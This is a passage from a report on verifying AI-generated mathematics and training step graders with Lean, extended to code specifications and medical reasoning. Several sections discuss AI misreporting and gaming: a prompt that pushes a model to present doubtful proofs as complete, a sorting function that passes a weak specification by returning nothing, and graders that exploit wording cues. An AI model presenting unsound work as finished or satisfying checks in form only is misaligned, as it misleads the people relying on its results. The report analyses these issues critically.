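In words, the zeta function is not zero at any complex number *s* whose real part is greater than 7/8. Somebody who knows what the zeta function is can check in minutes that the Lean statement means this. The usual zeta function is infinite at *s* = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value of about −0.98 there. That value isn't zero, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

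The person checking the statement still relies on Mathlib's definition, which was public long before the release. Leech and colleagues also link to an outside check that reproduced the Lean result.

In November, Levent Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded this result. unwire.hk reports that his proof also covers Dirichlet *L*-functions, a related family for which OpenAI's paper makes the same claim. Sutherland also tested the statement of Alpöge's proof by checking whether it could be used to prove other claims known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). This test is useful because an accidentally trivial statement would not imply those claims.

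### Hilbert's tenth problem depends on two other papers

Another manuscript in the release addresses a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. The original problem is to find an algorithm that decides whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists. The question remained open for solutions in fractions. An equation can have a solution in fractions but not in whole numbers, as 2*x* = 1 does.

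One way to extend the 1970 result would be to describe the whole numbers using equations about fractions, but nobody had found a suitable description. OpenAI's 62-page manuscript uses a different method. Leech and colleagues found that it relies on two other papers in the same release, one about elliptic curves and one about a case of the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture. As of October 10, nobody had confirmed either paper.

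A specialist could therefore find every step of the 62 pages correct and still not know whether the result is true. A Lean proof that assumed the two other results would leave the same uncertainty. The October 7 withdrawals involved this kind of dependence, since a sign error in one paper also led to the withdrawal of the two that built on it.

By contrast, four other papers in the release cite the zero-free region and could rely on it because Lean had already checked that theorem. Their own arguments might still be wrong.

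### Reviewing the results without Lean proofs

People still have to check the roughly 216 main results without Lean proofs, and there is some reason to expect errors. According to thezvi, the prompt told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution." This may encourage a model to present a doubtful proof as complete. Suppose it wrote convincing but wrong proofs for only 1% of the roughly 3,600 problems it could not solve, or 36 problems. If OpenAI caught none of these proofs, all 36 would be among the 216 results, and one in six of those results would be wrong.

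The true rate may be much lower. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. This list would help outsiders estimate how often the model produces a wrong proof, especially if it included the failed attempts.

For now, mathematicians mostly choose manuscripts in their own fields. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 in number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the summaries, which fill about 40 pages, overwhelming to read. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first.

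The writing makes review harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the manuscripts he looked at did a better job of citing other authors.

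OpenAI records corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public. It also sought advice from AGMAI, an unpaid group of nine academics at the Institute for Advanced Study. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that, before the release, AGMAI had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing time behind each result and to include formal proofs where possible. OpenAI supplied prompts for only ten of the results. AGMAI stressed that its advice was not an endorsement of the mathematics, so the advice does not count as refereeing.

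Later in October, OpenAI tried something closer to refereeing. It asked a group of outside experts to examine and explain a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The hypothesis says roughly that certain problems have no fast algorithm, and hundreds of papers rely on it. The group includes the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, so they are well placed to judge the proof. But there are too few such groups to check hundreds of manuscripts.

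OpenAI left the release of the materials for its physics results to another expert group. The company said it had finished a Lean proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but it did not publish the exact statement. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the physicist Peter Woit objects that readers cannot tell what "existence" means here. He first suspected the result covered only a small volume of space, which would be much weaker than a result for all of space. He later added that OpenAI seemed to be claiming the stronger result. Without the statement, outsiders cannot check whether it matches the claimed result, even if the Lean proof is perfect. AGMAI called on OpenAI to release the details immediately.

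### Importance, credit and explanation

A correct theorem may not be important. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in OpenAI's release were so specific that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them, and suggested the model might have posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. Lean does not check whether a problem is important, and Buzzard's seven relevant manuscripts out of 30 suggest that specialists will ignore many correct ones.

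A theorem may also have been proved before, even if the new proof is valid. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on the Erdős website means only that its owner, Thomas Bloom, does not know of a solution. People also miss earlier solutions. According to *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Tao solved problem 987 and formalized his solution in Lean without knowing that Erdős had solved it himself.

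Disputes over credit are harder to resolve. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. A Lean proof does not record where its ideas came from, so it cannot help settle this dispute.

A Lean proof doesn't have to explain why a theorem is true. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft guide to the methods in Alpöge's Riemann proof, and Alpöge plans to rewrite his argument more readably. ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か* notes that people are still working to understand the theory behind it. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences for the same purpose. These efforts may produce methods that other mathematicians can use, even if they don't make anyone more confident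 in the theorem.

### A certified theorem can have a false step in its text

The formalized manuscripts may look like a ready-made training set for a step grader, since Lean has confirmed about 156 main results. But a correct theorem can accompany a faulty written proof. Consider this proof that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*:

1. *n*² + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1).
2. *n* is even.
3. Therefore *n*(*n* + 1) is even.

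Step 2 is false whenever *n* is odd. A Lean proof of the same theorem could use the fact that either *n* or *n* + 1 is even. The kernel would accept that proof, but the written proof would still contain the error. If someone then labelled all three written steps correct, a grader trained on those labels would learn to accept a false step.

Longer papers can contain more such differences. People edited OpenAI's zeta paper to make it more readable, and the Lean check doesn't cover their edits. Alpöge's theorem confirms the zero-free region a second time but doesn't confirm any step of the 199-page argument.

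To grade step 2 itself, somebody has to translate that sentence into Lean, which can then refute it with *n* = 1. But somebody also has to check that each translated sentence matches the original, including any assumptions it takes from earlier in the proof. The zeta theorem required this check for nine lines of Lean, while grading the steps of the paper would require checking a translation of every claim in 199 pages.

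## LeanPRM: Lean labels for steps written in ordinary language

In LeanPRM, a method from October 2026, a model writes each step twice, once in prose and once in Lean, which avoids having to translate a finished proof into Lean. Lean checks the formal version, and the result becomes the label for the prose. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used these labels, and no human ones, to train a step grader that reads only prose.

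### From theorem to step label

The method works as follows:

1. A model receives a theorem that somebody has already stated in Lean. It writes a proof in numbered steps, each with a sentence of prose and the Lean code that carries it out.
2. Lean compiles the proof. Steps before the first failure count as correct. The failing step and all later ones count as incorrect.
3. A second model call reads the steps and Lean's error message, and decides whether the mathematics or only the Lean code is at fault. If it is only the code, this call may repair it once without changing the mathematics. If the proof compiled, the call checks that the prose matches the Lean.
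4. The grader trains on the prose and the labels alone.

The writing model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, gets one attempt and never sees Lean's output. If it saw the output, it would fix its mistakes or give up, and the researchers wanted mistakes made while trying to succeed.

They also tried to keep the prose from revealing the labels. They rejected prose containing words such as "tactic" or "compiler", and dropped flawed proofs whose failing step included phrases that admitted the error, such as "does not follow". These filters missed some cases. One proof had to give, for any bound *N*, a number above *N* with a certain property. It used the number 1, and the failing step included the phrase "the weak point of this attempted construction" to describe this choice, so a grader could label the step from its wording alone.

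### The reward for a grader that flags only step 6

In one six-step proof in the dataset, step 5 claims without justification that conjugation by *y* fixes *x*, meaning that *yxy*⁻¹ = *x*. This is equivalent to *xy* = *yx*, but the order of multiplication usually matters for objects such as matrices or rotations. Steps 1 to 4 therefore count as correct, and steps 5 and 6 as incorrect.

During training, the grader labels every step and gives an overall verdict. For a flawed proof like this one, its reward is:

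reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps passed × share of incorrect steps caught) + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

A grader that flags only step 6 passes all four correct steps and catches one of the two incorrect ones. Its verdict on the whole proof is right, so it earns 0.7 × (1 × 0.5) + 0.3 = 0.65. The table compares this with other answers.

| Steps flagged | Correct steps passed | Incorrect steps caught | Reward |
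|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.825 |
| Only 6 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0.65 |
| All six | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.30 |
| None | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 |

Multiplying the two shares keeps a grader from earning much by giving every step the same label. In a sound proof, a single false alarm reduces the reward to 0. The grader gets credit for the steps only if it passes all of them, and the false alarm also makes its verdict wrong.

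### Lean labels against human labels

The final dataset has 10,634 proofs and 152,005 step labels. In 6,370 of the proofs, every step is labelled correct. To compare these labels with human ones, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, one on LeanPRM and the other on PRM800K. Both training runs used the same settings and 32,000 examples, counting repeats.

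The table shows their scores on five benchmarks, each with its own measure. LeanPRM-Bench consists of 200 proofs held back from training, and a grader gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. PRMBench tests whether a grader finds the first error. IMO-GradingBench contains human-graded proofs for 30 Olympiad-level problems. The last column gives the range for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which received instructions but no training for the task.

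| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 71.7–80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0–86.0 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 79.8–84.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.1–48.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 80.7–85.4 |

The LeanPRM grader beat the PRM800K grader on four of the five benchmarks. The results on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench matter most, because people graded those proofs but had no part in making the training labels. General practice at mathematics doesn't explain the gains, because a third copy of the model, trained to solve problems, did not become a better grader even though its share of right answers rose from 30.0% to 47.5%.

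The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from Lean. LeanPRM consists of proofs, while PRM800K consists of solutions to problems with short answers, so training on proofs may have helped regardless of how the steps were labeled. The researchers did not have a language model label the same proofs for comparison.

Training on PRM800K gave better results on ProcessBench than training on LeanPRM, which barely improved on the untrained model. Many ProcessBench solutions resemble those in PRM800K. The benchmarks also have different standards. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, while LeanPRM marks the first step that lacks one. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this difference in standards explains most of the gap, but they have not tested it. As one of their graders trained for longer, the number of ProcessBench solutions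 in which it marked an error too early rose from 158 to 379. This increase fits their explanation, but it would also occur if training on LeanPRM's labels had made the grader reject sound steps.

The gains are smaller when the grader has to choose among proofs. Given 16 proofs of an IMO-GradingBench problem, the LeanPRM grader picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K grader and 32.4% for random choice.

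The frontier models are still much better at grading Olympiad-level proofs. They lead the small grader by at least 14 points on IMO-GradingBench and 8 on Hard2Verify. A version that trained about three times as long, partly on other data, reached 71.8 on IMO-GradingBench and 79.0 on Hard2Verify. It also outscored three of the four frontier models on LeanPRM-Bench, but that benchmark's labels come from the same process as this version's training data. In one proof, it missed a simple error, accepting an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient that all four frontier models caught.

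### Sound steps that Lean rejected

A sound step can fail Lean's check because the code written for it is wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give the example of a proof that 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1 whenever *d* divides *n*. Step 3 uses the fact that *x* − *y* divides *xᵐ* − *yᵐ*. The Lean code referred to the right theorem in Mathlib, but in a form that the installed version did not accept, so the proof failed at step 3.

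This can happen in other ways. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that a step can be true but unusable at that point in a Lean proof, for example because it mentions an object that the proof has not introduced. Lean's automatic routines may also fail to prove an inequality obvious to a reader.

The second model call is supposed to catch these cases. It sorts errors into ten classes, six for faulty mathematics and four for faulty formalization. To test the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 audit a sample of proofs without seeing how they were labelled. It disagreed with the label on only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect.

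In a second audit, Claude Opus 5 checked 30 rejected steps from each of six classes. It judged 23 to 28 of the 30 steps sound in each of the four formalization classes, so the researchers removed every proof whose first error was in one of these classes, just over a third of the flawed proofs. But it also judged 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two largest mathematical classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds. The researchers attribute this mostly to sound steps whose Lean code failed and that the second model call had misclassified as mathematical errors.

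Those two classes make up about half of the 4,264 flawed proofs remaining in the dataset. If 13 in 30 of them were wrongly rejected, about 940 proofs would have a sound step marked as the first error, even if the other classes contained no mistakes. The true number could be quite different, since a sample of 60 steps is compatible with rates from about 32% to 56%. Each mistake also causes all later steps in the proof to be labelled incorrect automatically.

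The auditor, Claude Opus 5, may have been too lenient and passed some faulty steps. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model in the same series, rejected only 38% of the flawed proofs in AdvancedMathBench. No mathematician has checked the disputed steps.

A proof in LeanPRM-Bench shows how difficult that can be. It concerns 1,985 different numbers whose prime factors are all below 26. Each number has a pattern, which is the set of those nine primes that divide it an odd number of times. The product of two numbers with the same pattern is always a square. Only 2⁹ = 512 patterns are possible, so any 513 of the numbers include such a pair. Step 5 sets aside one pair after another until at most 512 numbers remain, and concludes that *n* numbers give at least (*n* − 512)/2 pairs. Lean failed at this step, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that the argument does not justify the count.

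However, step 5 looks sound as a claim about pairs. The Lean version seems to count the square roots of the pairs' products instead, and two pairs can share a root: 2 × 18 and 4 × 9 both equal 36, so both give 6. The prose does not clearly switch from pairs to roots until step 6, where Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first flagged an error. The benchmark marked both models wrong and the longer-trained LeanPRM grader right, because the grader had flagged step 5. That grader may have learned to predict where Lean code fails, which isn't quite the same as finding errors in prose.

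All four frontier models mislabelled this proof and 25 others. The label for at least one of the others depends on a convention. That proof stops before reaching a conclusion, and the benchmark marks its last step incorrect although the step is harmless. LeanPRM-Bench is therefore poor evidence that a small grader can match frontier models.

### What material the method can cover

The method needs theorems already stated in Lean. In the dataset, 98% of the proofs use theorems from two large collections, NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean-Workbook, which mostly cover algebra, inequalities and number theory. Only six proofs come from ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics. The dataset therefore provides little evidence about whether Lean labels can teach a grader to judge research-level proofs.

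The two main collections also differ in difficulty. About 75% of the NuminaMath-LEAN proofs in the dataset are flawed, compared with under 6% of those from Lean-Workbook. A grader could exploit this by learning to recognize a proof's source. To prevent this, the researchers repeated examples so that each source contributed as many sound proofs as flawed ones.

The other limit is the writing model's skill in Lean, especially since it gets no feedback. If each step had a 1% chance of failing only because of its code, a 14-step proof, about the average here, would have an 87% chance of avoiding any such failure, but a 200-step proof would have only a 13% chance. The single repair attempt would save some of the proofs that fail this way. Claude's agents could keep correcting their code when they formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, but letting LeanPRM's writer do that would remove the mistakes that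 the method is meant to collect.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues expect the method to produce harder material as models improve. That is plausible, but someone would still have to state the harder theorems in Lean, and the grader would see only the kinds of mistake that Claude makes.

The prose also has to match the Lean, and this gets harder as the mathematics becomes more specialized. In *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024), experts checked Gemini 1.5 Pro's prose versions of theorems from Mathlib. They accepted 87.5% of those about basic concepts but only 57.5% of a random sample. Lu and colleagues also found that Lean proofs usually could not be translated perfectly, because they rely on lemmas with no counterpart in ordinary language. Current models are much better, and LeanPRM writes both versions together rather than translating one into the other,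 but it still relies on a model to confirm that they match.

A mismatch between the Lean theorem and the original competition problem hardly matters here, because the grader only has to learn whether each step follows. It can learn that just as well from a proof of the wrong theorem.

### Exact labels on logic and school mathematics

FoVer, an earlier method, avoids having to match prose to code by training the grader on formal steps. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had small models write formal solutions to logic exercises and grade-school word problems. They labelled 20,000 steps of each kind automatically, using the program Z3 for the logic exercises and the proof assistant Isabelle for the word problems.

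Z3 can determine whether a set of logical statements could all be true together. Suppose the premises are "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A", and a model has to prove C. It writes:

1. A is true, and if A then B. Therefore B.
2. B is true, and if A then B. Therefore C.

Z3 checks a step by testing whether the step's premises and the opposite of its conclusion can all be true together. For step 1, these are "A", "if A then B" and "not B", which can't all be true, so the step is valid. For step 2, they are "B", "if A then B" and "not C", which can all be true, so the step is invalid. C does follow from the original premises, but step 2 cites the wrong premise.

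Training on these formal steps improved the grading of ordinary prose. Kamoi and colleagues tested their graders on ProcessBench by measuring how often a grader scored a correct step above an incorrect one. A grader based on Llama 3.1 8B improved from 67.4% to 77.3%, and one based on Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 75.9% to 85.8%. On ProcessBench's two sets of Olympiad problems, the gains ranged from about 7 to 12 points, although the training data used grade-school mathematics.

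This is another case of easy-to-hard generalization, and the models had probably already learned most of the harder mathematics. The gains were smaller when the graders picked the best of seven solutions to mathematics problems. The average share of right answers rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with Llama, and from 64.8% to 66.2% with Qwen.

The graders also learned a standard that can be too strict for prose. One problem asked for the whole number *x* for which *x*/7 lies between 3/5 and 7/9. One solution found that *x* must be less than 245/45 and rounded this to 5.44. The rounding doesn't affect the answer, which is 5, but the trained grader lowered the step's score from 1.00 to 0.68. In a formal proof, 245/45 = 5.44 would be false.

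### When the model writes the formal steps itself

A developer who wants Lean proofs does not need a grader for prose. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used Lean's verdicts directly as a reward for models that write only Lean. Each command in a successful proof received a reward of 1. In a failed proof, each command before the first error received −0.05, and the first error and everything after it received −0.1. The models also received a reward for the result of the whole proof.

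The improvement was modest. With 64 attempts per problem, one model's success rate on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems in Lean, rose from 56.7% to 59.2%. Rewarding only whole proofs would have given about half of that gain. On ProofNet, the rate stayed at about 19%.

The labels in this experiment do not have LeanPRM's noise problem. The model's task is to write working Lean, so a command that Lean rejects for getting a theorem's name wrong is in fact wrong. The same rejection becomes a false label only when it is applied to a sound step written in prose.

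Other developers want prose that a machine can check, so the model must write both the prose and a formal proof. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, tried this with a seven-billion-parameter model and logic puzzles. They first asked for reasoning in prose followed by a full Lean proof. The model earned the full reward, which required a right answer and a verified proof, on only 13.8% of the hard puzzles and 4.4% of a harder set. The proofs that compiled were often a single command that calls an automatic routine. Such a proof can confirm the answer but gives almost no evidence about whether the individual steps in the prose are correct.

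In their own method, PRoSFI, the model follows each step of prose with the step's conclusion in formal notation and a list of the earlier steps or premises it depends on. A separate program then tries to prove that the conclusion follows, so the model never has to write a formal proof. The table shows the share of puzzles with both a right answer and valid reasoning after each kind of training.

| Reward used in training | Hard puzzles | Harder set |
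|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 22.0% | 11.9% |
| Right answers and full Lean proofs | 33.1% | 10.5% |
| Right answers and PRoSFI's checked steps | 76.1% | 56.1% |

Chen and colleagues write that asking for full Lean proofs made accuracy and reasoning worse, but in their results this happened only on the harder set. On the hard puzzles, by contrast, accuracy rose by one percentage point, and the share of puzzles with both a right answer and valid reasoning rose by 11. A language model judged whether the reasoning was valid, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though the gap between PRoSFI and the other methods is large.

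Unlike most written mathematics, PRoSFI's puzzles also came with their premises in formal notation. A step's formal conclusion may leave out part of what its prose says, so the step can pass the check even when the prose contains an error.

### Accepted steps and rejected steps

When Lean accepts a step, that is good evidence that the written step is correct, provided the Lean version matches it and follows the same reasoning. LeanPRM's first audit supports this, as only one of the proofs labelled correct was disputed. A rejection is much weaker evidence that the step is wrong, because the fault may be in the Lean code, and so far only a language model has been used to tell faulty code from faulty mathematics.

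Negative labels would be more reliable if Lean proved that the rejected steps were false, as the Logos tool did with the claim that Kevin Buzzard had missed. This would work for the identity with the wrong coefficient, which a single set of numbers can refute. It would not work for many of the unjustified assumptions, LeanPRM's largest class of error, because an unjustified claim can still be true. Whether such a step counts as an error depends on how much detail readers expect, and ProcessBench and LeanPRM already differ on that.

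## Software, medicine and science: where proof checking covers part of the work or none

A proof assistant can check mathematics because people can state mathematical claims exactly. They can often do the same with claims about a computer program. They can rarely state the steps of medical or scientific reasoning that exactly, so graders in those fields rely on documents, experts and, where possible, experiments.

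### A sorting function that loses its input

A formal specification is an exact statement of what a program must do. Once someone has written one, a model can write a proof that the program meets it for every possible input, and Lean can check that proof. A person still has to judge the specification but does not have to read the code or the proof.

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. This function passes:

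```lean
def mySort (l : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem mySort_ordered (l : List ℕ) :
    (mySort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  simp [mySort]
```

The function ignores its input and always returns an empty list. An empty list has no two items in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and the kernel accepts the proof. The specification is missing a requirement that the output contain the same items as the input, which can itself be misstated in several ways. The table shows what different specifications allow for the input [3, 1, 3].

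| The output must be in order and… | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| (nothing else) | [] |
| have the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| contain the same values as the input | [1, 3] |
| contain each value as often as the input does | none |

Even the last specification leaves out speed. A function could satisfy it by trying every ordering until it finds a sorted one, but 20 different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. At a billion a second, trying them all would take 77 years. According to *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), none of the main benchmarks for verified code measures speed.

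### Proofs about programs have become cheap

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduce *VERINA*, a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean that scores code, specifications and proofs separately. They call a specification sound if it accepts only correct programs, and complete if it accepts every correct program. The first sorting specification is complete but not sound. One that required the same items in strictly increasing order would be sound but not complete, because no output for [3, 1, 3] could satisfy it.

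VERINA tests a model's specification partly with examples. A typical task has 5 correct pairs of input and output and 12 incorrect ones. For the sorting function, an incorrect pair might be the input [3, 1, 3] with the output []. The first specification accepts this pair, which exposes the fault. Anyone who knows what sorting means can supply such examples, even if they can't read a formal specification, but the examples will catch only the faults that somebody thought of.

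In 2025 the best general-purpose model on one benchmark, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 52.3%. When given the benchmark's code and specification, it could prove that the code met the specification for only 4.9%. Proofs are no longer the bottleneck, since Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, report that a system running many copies of Claude Fable 5 resolved all 189 proof tasks. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports proofs of every theorem in another benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The VeriContest paper leaves open how well this would work for customers' software, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

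"Resolved" can also mean that the system proved the code does not meet its specification. Ganguly and colleagues do not say how often this happened on VERINA, but they list an earlier system, from the company Harmonic, that proved 160 tasks and resolved 183, so it must have refuted 23. In each of those 23, the code or the specification was wrong, although both had passed the benchmark's tests and at least two of its authors had reviewed each task.

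The same prover still fails on many statements about harder programs. Ganguly and colleagues had a model write solutions to programming puzzles in Rust, a language widely used in industry, and translated them into Lean. Proofs about such programs must deal with details that mathematicians can ignore, such as a number growing too large for the computer to store. Another model wrote statements about what the programs do. With a limit of 30 minutes per statement, the system proved 1,054 of 2,000, refuted none and left nearly all the others unresolved, so a step grader would get no label for those.

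### Half of one benchmark's specifications were wrong

The best evidence on how well people write specifications comes from an audit of CLEVER, a similar benchmark with 161 tasks and human-written reference specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents for the audit, reported in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, and found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all 80 findings.

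Most of these errors were slips in writing Lean. In 15 tasks, the specification used "and" where it needed "if… then". For example, a function might need to return the largest item of any non-empty list. No program can meet the specification "the list is not empty and the result is its largest item", because it is false whenever the list is empty. In 21 other tasks, the author had misread the description of what the program should do.

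A successful proof does not rule out such errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs and proved them correct against 34 of the flawed specifications. A different test revealed most of the flaws. In that test, a model wrote its own specification from the plain-language description and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. When the two differ, a model can often produce an input that they treat differently, which a person can judge much more easily than a page of logic. The test would miss a mistake that both specifications share. When Claude's own specifications were wrong, they usually lacked a requirement, as the sorting function's specification did.

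Thirteen more descriptions had several reasonable readings. The right reading depends on what the person who asked for the program wanted, so neither a proof nor a comparison can determine it.

Running a program is an independent check on whether it does what people need, and errors often show up within seconds. An existing program can also serve as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, agents look for a faster version of a function and prove that it gives the same output as the original for every input. They found verified improvements for 156 of VERINA's 189 tasks. Nobody has to write down what the function should do, but the faster version keeps any bugs in the original.

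Programs also split well into sub-claims, because each function can have its own specification. Software is therefore the one field of the three where most of the methods for mathematics carry over.

### Checking medical reasoning against guidelines

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, but it has authoritative documents. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) used guidelines and other medical texts to label the steps of answers to exam questions. A large language model marked each step of a smaller model's reasoning correct or incorrect, using the question, its correct answer and passages found by a search program. The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter step grader on these labels. The grader also reads the passages but does not see the correct answer. Preparing the training data cost less than $20.

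One question is about the cause of eye problems in a 46-year-old woman with double vision, eye pain, weight loss and an enlarged thyroid. In steps 1 and 2 of its answer, the model correctly connects her bulging eyes to thyroid disease. In step 5 it blames overactive sympathetic nerves, and in step 6 it picks the matching answer. The right answer was a build-up of material in the eye socket. According to one of the passages, overactive nerves can pull back the eyelids in any patient with an overactive thyroid, but symptoms such as double vision occur only in Graves' disease, in which the immune system attacks the tissue around the eyes.

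The large model marked steps 1 and 2 correct and steps 5 and 6 incorrect, as a medical expert did. The usual automatic method, which continues the reasoning from each step and checks the final answer, gave all four steps low scores. The smaller model rarely recovered from its error about the nerves, so even its sound early steps seldom led to the right answer.

Yun and colleagues compared the labels with experts' marks on 180 steps. The correlation was 0.74 for easier questions and 0.71 for harder ones, where the usual method's correlation was at most 0.34. Few step-labelling methods have had even this much independent testing. However, the 180 steps come from only six questions, and the large model had the answer key, which nobody has for a real patient.

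The trained grader is useful, but it accounts for only part of the headline gains. Llama 3.1 8B answered 68.8% of questions correctly on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. A majority vote among 64 attempts raised this to 74.9%, and weighting the votes by the grader's scores raised it to 78.2%, so the grader contributed about a third of the total gain. The grader also helped choose diagnoses for simulated patients, a task that was not in its training data.

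*C-MIG* (2026) objects that step rewards from a stronger model are limited by that model's competence. Letting the model consult documents relaxes this limit for the facts they contain, but it still has to find the right passage and decide whether it applies.

### What guidelines leave open

In another example from Yun and colleagues, an answer claimed that a blockage in a fetus's urethra can cause too much amniotic fluid, but according to the retrieved text it causes too little. A person with no medical training could use that passage to mark the step incorrect. Documents can therefore raise the annotator ceiling for general medical facts and for simple rules, such as which drug to try first for a given condition.

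A guideline cannot show whether a particular patient's vague discomfort counts as the symptom named in the rule, how much the patient minds a side effect, or whether the doctor forgot to ask about another illness. Forgetting to ask resembles missing a case in a proof.

*Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) points out that different guidelines can lead to the same clinical outcome through different decisions. A grader that compares an answer with one reference route would wrongly penalise the others. The paper's method averages over several possible routes but rewards the steps only if the final answer is correct, so it still needs an answer key.

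*FaithMed* (2026) instead grades how a model uses evidence. Its criteria cover asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the result. These criteria allow for different routes to an answer, but deciding whether a model appraised a study properly takes more judgement than looking up a fact.

### When physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, measured how often physicians disagree when grading AI answers to health questions. They analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of such answers. Each verdict records whether an answer met one criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

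Physicians gave a passing verdict 77% of the time, so two who passed answers at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of cases. Treating every case as having two judges gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.36, close to the 0.34 for Uesato and colleagues' annotators on grade-school arithmetic. HealthBench measured agreement between physicians differently and reported 55% to 75%. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

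Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of their disagreement. Differences between individuals account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed how often physicians split. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a question multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5. Real medical uncertainty had no such effect, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should mention it. Clearer cases would remove some of the disagreement, but Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of it with any feature they measured.

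One patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether a medical decision was right, even though outcomes are the obvious independent standard. If the right drug cures 70% of patients and the wrong one cures 60%, the right choice will still fail three patients in ten. A trial would need about 350 patients on each drug to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would show which drug is better on average, but it wouldn't grade any step in a doctor's reasoning about one patient.

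Guidelines draw on such trials, so a grader that checks steps against the guidelines indirectly uses evidence from patients' outcomes. That evidence is weakest for patients unlike those in the trials, such as people with several illnesses at once.

### Scientific questions and their answer keys

GPQA, an older benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows how much expertise matters. As *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts, people who had or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with web access and over 30 minutes on average. Random guessing would give 25%. If people guessed at random whenever they did not know the answer, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the others about 12%.

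The experts' score rises to 74% when mistakes they recognised afterwards are left out. Even then, they disagreed on about a quarter of the questions with the answer key, which another expert had written.

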